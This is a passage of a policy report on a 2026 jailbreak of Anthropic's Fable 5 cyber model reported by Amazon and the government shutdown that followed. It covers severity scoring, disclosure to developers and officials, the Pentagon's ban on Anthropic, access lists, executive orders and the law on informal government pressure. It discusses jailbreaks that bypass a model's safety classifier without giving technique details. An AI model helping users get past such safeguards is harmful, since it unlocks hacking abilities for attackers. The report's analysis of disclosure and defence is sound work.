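The jailbreak scores 10 out of 12 on the administration's account and 5 on Anthropic's. Anthropic's account includes a zero for capability gain, which would give the jailbreak the lowest rating whatever its total. If Anthropic were wrong only about capability gain, its total would rise to 8.

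The administration's score of three for capability gain depends on the bypass having unlocked something close to the full abilities of Mythos, as an official suggested to Fox Business. Nothing published supports that. The available evidence best supports a score of zero or one, although testing the bypass on difficult, unknown flaws could change that.

Moussouris argued that Amazon's requests were ordinary defensive work, which would raise the finding's score for discoverability even though it makes the finding seem less alarming. If the requests were ordinary, many programmers could stumble on the same bypass, and Anthropic's draft gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. Her claim that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour would also be a reason to raise the rating, unless the capability gain were zero.

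The zero rule is sensible, because it keeps developers from treating every refusal a user gets around as an emergency. But when one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the rule makes other companies' jailbreaks count as less serious. The rule also happens to favour Anthropic in the dispute that prompted the draft, so it matters that Amazon, whose researchers reported the jailbreak, is helping to write the draft.

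Kumari reports another approach from Microsoft, which says an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. That works well after an attack, but on June 11 officials knew of no attack whose consequences they could measure.

A shared scale still leaves open who should do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have reason to play them down because they advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals, with published statistics on how often a company overrules those experts. In the Fable 5 case, such an expert would have needed a few days, Amazon's report and access to the model.

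### How software security handles the same problem

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells its maker privately and agrees not to publish it for a limited time, typically a few months, while the maker fixes it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, protects users from attackers who would read about the flaw before a fix existed, and the deadline prevents the maker from hiding the flaw indefinitely.

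When a flaw affects several companies, an intermediary can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports since 1988, arranged repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. They describe the system as a compromise that researchers and companies fought over for years.

AI developers have nothing as well established. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about biological and similar weapons, but only from researchers who sign confidentiality agreements that can bind them indefinitely. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

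Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better because anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic launched it only after the shutdown. Amazon hardly needed a public form in June because it was a Glasswing partner and could reach Anthropic's staff directly.

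To block a jailbreak, a developer can change the classifier on its own service and on the clouds. It doesn't have to wait for millions of people to install an update, as it would with a browser flaw, so a secrecy period of days may sometimes be enough. But the fix can make the model worse for honest users, and the same technique may work on other companies' models. If Anthropic's tests are right, OpenAI and Moonshot arguably had as much reason to see Amazon's report as Anthropic did.

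### Developer, government or both

The case for telling the developer first is that only the developer can retrain the classifier or explain what the model would have done on a harder task. It can often confirm or dismiss a report within hours. Officials who hear first may have to act on a summary they cannot check, and their tools can be much less precise. In June, officials used an export control that covered only foreign nationals, but every customer lost access. Developers may also share less in future with a platform that reports its partners to the government without warning.

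However, a developer has a commercial reason to dispute a finding and may be slow to act on it. In Gleave's experience, AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Officials may know from intelligence that a hostile group is looking for this weakness, and they can warn banks or power companies that the developer has no contact with. They can also ask whether rival models share the problem, as Jassy reportedly feared.

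Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearinghouse that would tell affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, with the finding kept secret for a short period. For a serious finding, this seems better than telling only one of them. The developer could start on a repair while government testers checked its claims, and it would be clear later who knew what. It would work only if officials also accepted some restraint, since responding to every report with an order would discourage people from reporting. For a minor finding, telling the developer should be enough.

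Parts of this system are starting to appear. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The White House opened a clearinghouse the same month, but Moussouris describes its job as coordinating fixes for software flaws, which is a different task from grading jailbreaks.

A platform can be justified in calling officials before the developer in a few situations: when an attack on a hospital or power grid is already under way, when the developer is unreachable or has refused to act, or when the developer's own staff are under suspicion. Even then, the platform should normally tell the developer within minutes unless doing so would tip off a suspect. A platform that fears what a jailbreak might do on harder targets has good reason to bring in the government quickly, but it should still tell the developer.

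On the public record, Amazon's finding did not clearly meet any of these conditions. Nobody has shown that attackers were using the technique, and Amazon had close contacts at Anthropic. Amazon may well have told Anthropic first. If it did, its call to the government looks much more like ordinary disclosure to both the developer and the government.

If Amazon believed Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave online, it could also have stopped offering the model on Bedrock while Anthropic investigated, provided its contract allowed this. Instead, AWS kept the model on Bedrock until Anthropic asked it to revoke access.

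## Government limits on who may use a model, and how cloud platforms applied them

The June 12 order restricted users by nationality, but the cloud platforms cut off everyone who used Fable 5. The US government also limited access to frontier models in two other ways in 2026. In March the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from defence work, but the platforms kept selling Claude to other customers. In June officials began helping to decide which organisations could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The platforms could interpret the Pentagon's ban, but they had much less say in which organisations were chosen.

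### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain.

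On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in work for the department. Fortune (2026) reported broad criticism of the decision, because the government had designed the rule for threats from foreign adversaries.

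The Pentagon has accepted similar-sounding limits from another supplier. In July, OpenAI said its military contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact contract terms may differ from those Anthropic wanted, so the comparison is imperfect.

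### How the platforms read the ban

The ban's scope was unclear at first. Communicate Online's *Google, Microsoft continue non-defense work with Anthropic after Pentagon blacklist* reports that Hegseth said contractors and suppliers connected to the military could not work with Anthropic at all. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, so under that interpretation they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had dropped Anthropic, it could have struggled to serve anyone, because it runs Claude largely on computing rented from cloud platforms.

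The formal notice seems to have been much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered Claude only when customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts. In remarks quoted in *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026), he added that the law required Hegseth to use the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. He argued that the Pentagon therefore could not stop even its own contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

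The three cloud platforms took much the same view. Microsoft told reporters that its lawyers had studied the designation (CNN, carried by KQ2). A day later, Google said it understood that the determination "does not preclude us" from working with Anthropic outside defence, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon gave its customers a similar assurance the same day.

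| Platform | What it excluded | Where it kept selling Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The Pentagon as a customer, and defence projects with Anthropic | Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry |
| Google | Defence projects | Google Cloud, including Vertex AI |
| Amazon | Work for the Pentagon | Bedrock and GovCloud |

These assurances reached customers through the press. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* noted that none of the three companies had issued a public statement of its own. Defence contractors had to rely on a few sentences from spokespeople to work out what they could still do with Claude.

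The sentences also differed slightly in meaning. A platform can easily turn away the Pentagon itself because it knows which accounts belong to the department, but excluding "work for the Pentagon" is much harder. For example, an engineering firm might have one team designing parts for navy ships and another designing parts for passenger ferries, both using Claude through the same AWS account. AWS cannot tell from the account which team sent a request, and it has promised customers not to look through their prompts.

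In practice, a contractor has to separate its government work from its other work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that contractors may have to identify and report any use of Anthropic's products on government work, even indirect use, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether a contractor's payroll department could keep using Claude requires "case-by-case assessment".

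This is probably why the platforms could keep selling Claude in March but had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Contractors were responsible for obeying the Pentagon's ban, and they could do so by keeping Claude out of one kind of work. Under the June order, Anthropic itself faced criminal penalties if a foreign national gained access, and it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The Pentagon's ban was also less disruptive for some of its targets. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin told Fortune it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single model supplier.

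### The two court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. It won one case and lost the other.

The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the supply-chain risk designation, ruling that a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith is not such an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out.

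The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that the act covered Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas held that, whatever its motives, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

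Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

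The majority's reasoning could also apply to cloud platforms. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court focused on whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit a function the government considers necessary. Every cloud platform can do that to the customers it serves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a government customer that had not paid its bills. Microsoft's decision to disable services for an Israeli military unit is a closer parallel. If Microsoft enforced its terms of service against the Pentagon in the same way, this ruling would give the Pentagon an argument for designating Microsoft a supply-chain risk.

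On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties supported Anthropic in a brief. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they called the Pentagon's process a "sham" because Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination. The order of events is undisputed, but it does not by itself prove that his stated reasons were false.

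On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation remains in force for defence contractors until the full court takes the case.

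The administration has not treated Anthropic consistently. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept working with the company after the designation. Trump said after a G7 meeting in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. But in September the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, wrote that the department still considered the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

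### Project Glasswing

The Pentagon's ban covered only one area of work, whereas an approved list bars everyone who has not been chosen. Anthropic set up the first of these lists itself in April, when it created Project Glasswing to give selected organisations its strongest cyber model for defensive work.

The programme began with roughly 50 organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that on June 2 Anthropic announced an expansion to about 200. By then officials were also reviewing the names of organisations. No published rule required Anthropic to seek their approval, but the dispute over a South Korean telecoms company showed that ignoring officials could have serious consequences.

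Anthropic has named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as Glasswing partners. But the full membership was evidently not public, because the press had to work out which South Korean company the officials were worried about.

The platforms joined as users of the model, to defend their own systems. Google Cloud also distributes Mythos, as shown by its rules for the most capable outside models, which cover that family. A platform that checks customers' credentials presumably has to know who is on the list, even if the public does not.

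### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 26, two weeks into the shutdown, the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In its announcement, Anthropic described them as "a set of US organizations" but did not name them. If the outside estimate of about 100 is right and all of them already belonged to Glasswing, about half the programme's members still had no access. Anthropic said it was still working to restore access for domestic as well as international partners, so those still excluded included American organisations.

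This list had legal force because it worked as an exemption from the June 12 order. It is not public whether any of the three cloud platforms was on it.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a much smaller group. The Substack writer okhodjaev, drawing on press reports, gives the fullest account. The White House's cyber and science offices had asked OpenAI to stagger the release while agencies tested the model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without approval from agencies other than Commerce. OpenAI then limited the model to about 20 vetted organisations and gave the government their names.

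It is less certain who had the final say over those 20. An internal OpenAI memo, known only through a report first published by The Information, described the government as approving access customer by customer. If that description is right, OpenAI proposed the names and officials could refuse them, which suggests that officials wanted more than to know who was using the model.

Customers could use the preview only through OpenAI's own developer service and its coding tool, Codex, so companies that normally bought OpenAI's models through Azure or Bedrock had to wait. Keeping the preview off cloud platforms made the list easier to enforce because OpenAI alone checked every request. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after a 13-day preview, once the Commerce Department's testing body had finished its review.

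| Limit | Who chose | What lay behind it | Was the list public? | The platforms' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban | The Pentagon | Procurement law | No list needed | Kept selling outside defence |
| Glasswing | Anthropic, with officials later reviewing names | Anthropic's own policy | In part | Members; Google also a distributor |
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | The government, for organisations Anthropic wanted to serve | Export controls | Not in Anthropic's announcement | Unknown |
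| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval | A request from officials | No | Not distributors; membership unknown |

### The June 2 executive order

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI in late May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Officials had considered making government approval of new models compulsory, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly raised objections with him in person. The order Trump signed on June 2 was voluntary and cut the period of early government access from 90 days to at most 30.

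The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a process within 60 days, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
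2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public release. Some press reports described them as ending with the public release. Sacks said the process would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and that developers could run it alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

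The order does not mention cloud platforms or cover their role as hosts of other companies' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could come under it as developers of their own models, or a developer and officials could choose them as trusted partners. A host may need to install a model on its machines before launch, and the order leaves open whether giving the host a copy for that purpose would count as releasing the model to a partner.

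The order could also widen access for some organisations. It tells agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But as Mondaq points out, it gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon.

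A clause in section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the framework as a legal basis for blocking a release. But the clause applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the clause. A developer could not have sued to enforce the clause anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

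### What the government has built since

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Broadband Breakfast's late November article describes the testing under the order as voluntary and run by the NSA.

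The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether officials kept to the order. Keeping the test classified is reasonable, since a detailed list of what officials fear a model could do might help an attacker. But that is not a reason to keep the rules for choosing trusted partners secret. An excluded organisation cannot tell whether it failed to meet a standard, the developer never proposed it, or an official objected.

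Anthropic has promised more than the order asks for. On June 30, the day the government lifted the export controls, the company said it would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and show them its reports on misuse before publication. If Anthropic keeps these promises, officials should hear about the next serious jailbreak from the company, and a cloud platform would have less reason to call them first.

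### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary agreement, a White House accord with Trump, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Google is the only one of the three big cloud platforms that signed the accord, so Amazon and Microsoft have not made even this moral commitment. The accord still affects them indirectly, because they sell models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which did sign. But an auditor that looks only at how a developer manages itself might learn little about what happens to the developer's model on another company's cloud.

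### Whether this is licensing in all but name

A licensing system normally requires a company to get official permission before it acts, and punishes it for acting without permission. Critics say the government has built something similar for AI models while denying it. Mondaq calls the June order an attempt to get "a similar result through voluntary participation". Okhodjaev argues that the GPT-5.6 preview was close to preclearance in effect, with no published criteria and no way to appeal, and that it took place more than a month before the framework was due.

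The White House rejects this. After GPT-5.6 came out, a spokesperson told CNBC that the government had given no approval or clearance, that companies need none, and that release decisions are entirely theirs. The administration can also cite section 3(c) and Trump's rejection of a mandatory version. OpenAI has supported federal testing of advanced models, so it may have been fairly willing to wait.

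Between June 12 and June 30, Anthropic needed an actual export licence, or an exemption from one, to let foreign nationals use Mythos 5, so "in all but name" is too weak a description. The administration's denial makes sense only if it refers to the executive order, not to everything the government did that month.

GPT-5.6 is the harder case. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the 13-day wait was less than half of the 30 days in the order. But Lutnick's reported call came while Fable 5 was still offline under an order he had signed, so Altman could see without a written threat what might happen to a developer that officials considered uncooperative. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." If the accounts of the call and the memo are accurate, the critics are right about the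 wait. The White House could still be correct that no official formally approved the general release on July 9.

The framework finished in August may work differently. Officials may have improvised in June because they had no agreed process, and a fixed 30-day test could leave developers freer than a phone call from a cabinet secretary. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model but sets out their powers in a published law. The United States could publish its rules and still keep the framework voluntary.

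The best evidence against the critics would be a case in which a developer declined to offer a covered model for testing, released it anyway and suffered no consequences. Outsiders might not recognise such a case, because the threshold for covered models is classified. A cloud platform deciding whether to host the model might not know it was covered either, unless the developer or the government told it.

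## WikiLeaks in 2010 and the law on informal government pressure

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after a call from a cabinet secretary, and the White House later said that release decisions were entirely the company's. Amazon faced a similar dispute in 2010, when it stopped hosting WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, a day after a senator's staff asked about it.

An informal request is a government's question, advice or demand to a company without a court order, statute or formal directive behind it. US courts allow officials to persuade companies but not to coerce them into suppressing speech. The rule is fairly clear, but people who lose a service because of such a request can rarely prove what happened.

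### How Amazon dropped WikiLeaks

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing from a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. Attacks on its Swedish host, Bahnhof, started on November 28 and made the site hard to reach, so WikiLeaks moved to Amazon's servers (Associated Press, 2010). WikiLeaks didn't need anyone's approval because AWS was self-service and did not screen its customers.

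Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had already called that week for the federal government to shut WikiLeaks down, according to PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010). On Tuesday his committee's staff read in the press that Amazon was hosting the site and contacted the company. Among other things, they asked a press secretary whether Amazon planned to remove it, according to CT Mirror's *Lieberman, Amazon and Wikileaks* (2010). Amazon called back on Wednesday morning to say it was no longer hosting WikiLeaks.

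Lieberman himself announced Amazon's decision to drop WikiLeaks in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*. He called it "the right decision", wished Amazon had made it earlier, and urged every other company hosting WikiLeaks to do the same. He also said he would ask Amazon about the extent of its relationship with the site.

Amazon refused to comment for more than 24 hours. On Thursday it published a statement, which Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduces in full. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted the removal, and said it had successfully defended itself against large attacks on the site. It said it had removed WikiLeaks for breaking the terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and to ensure that the content injured nobody. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks plainly did not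 control the rights to classified documents. It also called it "not credible" that anyone could have edited 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect the innocent people they named.

WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying, as AFP reported in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

### Why outsiders could not tell

Some evidence supported Amazon's account. The terms it quoted were real, human rights groups had written to WikiLeaks about the danger to people named in the documents, and nobody has produced evidence of a threat from Lieberman's office. The press reports that alerted his staff could also have alerted Amazon's managers, who might have acted even without the call.

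But Amazon's reasons did not fit the facts very well. *Amazon Issues Statement on WikiLeaks* (2010) reports that James Ball, a journalist who volunteered for WikiLeaks, said the site had published only about 300 cables by then, all redacted by news organisations. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review in *Why Amazon Caved, and What It Means for the Rest of Us* (2010) that Amazon was hosting an index page, not the cables themselves. Boing Boing pointed out that US law gives the government no copyright in its own documents, although Amazon had written of "rights" in general, not copyright specifically.

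On Wednesday afternoon, the software company Tableau removed charts that WikiLeaks had published with its free tool. Tableau's *Why we removed the WikiLeaks visualizations* (2010) cites a rule about content rights much like Amazon's but, unlike Amazon, says openly that the company acted in response to Lieberman's public request. This proves that his request could influence a company, though not that it influenced Amazon. It also shows that a company can act on both its terms of service and a politician's request.

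The call might also have caused the removal without frightening anyone. Since AWS did not screen customers, its managers could have learned from the committee's questions that WikiLeaks was on their servers, checked the terms and decided for themselves to remove it. Amazon's denial seems to rule this out too, because the inquiry would still have prompted the decision in that case.

Outsiders would have seen the same call, removal and statement about the terms of service in each case. Emails written before the call, or a record of Amazon dropping other customers who published leaked documents, would have helped settle the matter, but Amazon released neither. Human Rights First (2010) asked Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to disclose which parts of the government had contacted the company. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, asked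 Amazon's employees to leak the story, according to Reason's *Leaker Calls on Leaker to Leak the WikiLeaks Story*. Lieberman's role was uncertain too. The Guardian, quoted in Salon's *Joe Lieberman emulates Chinese dictators* (2010), asked whether the Obama administration had pressed him to act.

Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, acknowledged it was impossible to know whether the call had directly caused the removal. Two paragraphs later, they wrote that Amazon had "caved to unofficial government pressure". The timing suggests the call at least hurried the decision, so they may well have been right, but they had no direct evidence.

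### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech, but it doesn't stop a private company from refusing to host something. Reitman and Hofmann noted that Amazon has its own First Amendment right to choose what it publishes. The government almost certainly could not have ordered WikiLeaks offline, because the Supreme Court had refused to let it block publication of the Pentagon Papers. An official can therefore achieve something by phoning a host that they could not lawfully order.

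The Supreme Court first dealt with this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect young people's morals sent a book distributor lists of "objectionable" publications. It reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions and told him that the local police also had the lists. A police officer then visited to check what he had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued.

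The commission argued that it was only giving advice, and it had no power to punish anyone itself. But the Court ruled for the publishers, because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and his compliance "was not voluntary". The Court also objected that no judge reviewed the commission's decisions, according to FIRE, a free speech organisation.

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for ads on Backpage, a classified advertising site with a large adult section. Both companies cut Backpage off. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment barred Dart from using his office to threaten the card companies with legal sanctions for helping future speech. The ruling is useful for thinking about cloud platforms because Visa and Mastercard supplied a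 service the publisher needed but did not publish the ads.

The most important recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. After a tip from a gun-control group, her department found that an insurance policy promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA) illegally covered intentional crimes.

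According to the NRA, she went much further in February 2018, two weeks after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that her department would be "less interested" in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters encouraging every insurer and bank she regulated to review its ties with the NRA. By the end of the year Lloyd's and two other firms had agreed to pay $13.3 million in fines and to stop offering NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful.

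All nine justices held that this conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement power to punish its advocacy. It made no difference whether Lloyd's saw her offer as a threat or as a reward for cooperating. The justices had to assume the NRA's allegations were true because the case had not reached trial. Vullo's lawyer said they were false, according to the ABA Journal.

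An appeals court had found the letters even-handed and lawful. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because it read them alongside the private meeting. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) calls this "a little confusing", since only Lloyd's and the department knew about the meeting when the letters went out. The objection is fair, but the case shows how a polite public letter can mislead outsiders about what an official has told a company in private.

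### The factors courts weigh

Several appeals courts use a four-part test to separate persuasion from coercion:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

No factor is decisive, and a court can find coercion even if the official has no direct power over the company. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately in *Vullo* to stress that the factors are only "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reports. He saw the main question as whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, acknowledges that the line is not always clear.

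Lieberman's contact with Amazon would probably have passed this test, at least on the public evidence. His staff asked questions and mentioned no penalty. As a senator he could not fine or prosecute Amazon, although Technology Liberation Front's *Does Wikileaks Have a First Amendment Case Against Joe Lieberman?* (2010) argued that a committee chairman can still harm a company by holding hearings or promoting legislation. He also said on television that "we've got to put pressure on any companies" that gave WikiLeaks access to the internet. That remark is the best evidence of a threat, but "pressure" can mean public criticism, which the law allows. Amazon's denial would have made it harder to prove that the company felt threatened.

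### Why many claims fail

Before a federal court considers whether an official coerced anyone, the person suing must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a ruling could remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

Two states and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Officials had been in frequent contact with the platforms. The White House had called on them to do more about vaccine misinformation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had flagged example posts. Lower courts ordered officials to stop coercing or significantly encouraging the platforms to suppress lawful speech.

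The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It held that each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform restricted that plaintiff's posts on it. The plaintiffs mostly could not show this. For example, three doctors complained that Twitter and LinkedIn had restricted them, but pointed to officials' contacts with Facebook. The platforms also had their own reasons to remove posts, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid-19 content before the contacts in question.

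Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the strongest evidence, but even she could not show that officials were likely to cause more restrictions. Officials' contacts with the platforms had largely died down by the time she sued in 2022. The Court also doubted that an order against officials would help, since the platforms could choose to keep enforcing the same policies.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says* quotes his warning that the ruling left a successful campaign of coercion as "an attractive model for future officials".

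WikiLeaks could have met some of these requirements more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs. It could name the senator, the host and the topic, and the call came a day before the removal. But it would still have had to show that Amazon acted because of a threat. An order forbidding further calls would not have required Amazon to host the site again.

A plaintiff can instead seek damages for past harm, but qualified immunity protects officials from paying them unless they broke law that was already clearly established. The NRA won its First Amendment argument at the Supreme Court, but the Court left the appeals court free to reconsider qualified immunity in Vullo's case. The appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to references in the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Legislators have even stronger protection for their legislative work.

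Technology Liberation Front suggested that WikiLeaks might sue Amazon for conspiring with Lieberman. But the statute it cited covers people who act under state law, so it was a poor fit for a federal senator.

The company that was pressured holds much of the evidence in such cases. The NRA's complaint was unusually detailed partly because an insurance broker's chairman had told it by phone that his firm was cutting ties to avoid losing its licence in New York. If the broker had cited its terms of business instead, the NRA would have known much less. A cloud platform with large government contracts has good reason to keep quiet about an official's call, and its customers may never learn of it.

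### When a company approaches the government

The coercion cases concern officials who pressure companies. By most accounts, Amazon itself approached officials in June 2026, so those cases do not restrict what it did. A company that volunteers information to the government is generally using its First Amendment right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", which courts apply to requests to agencies as well as to Congress.

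The right to petition the government does not depend on good motives. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against their trucking competitors, the Supreme Court held that seeking government action does not break antitrust law, even if the aim is to hurt a rival. But a company can lose this protection if its petition is a sham, and it can be liable for defamation if it knowingly lies. The right may not excuse a cloud platform that breaks a confidentiality agreement or privacy law by handing over customers' prompts.

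*Vullo* began with a tip from a private gun-control group, which reported the insurance policy to prosecutors, presumably to damage the NRA. The group was right that the policy was illegal, and the justices objected only to how Vullo allegedly used her power afterwards. By the same reasoning, if Amazon volunteered its finding about Fable 5, Anthropic's legal complaint would be against the Commerce Department's order.

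The coercion test would apply again if an official who received a warning then pressured someone else to act on it. If Amazon had told an official about the jailbreak and the official had threatened Google to make it drop the model, Amazon's warning would still be a petition, but the threat could be unlawful.

### Three invented requests

A Commerce Department official who phones a cloud platform about another company's model might ask a question, urge the platform to act, or back that urging with a threat.

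| | A question | A plea | A plea with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
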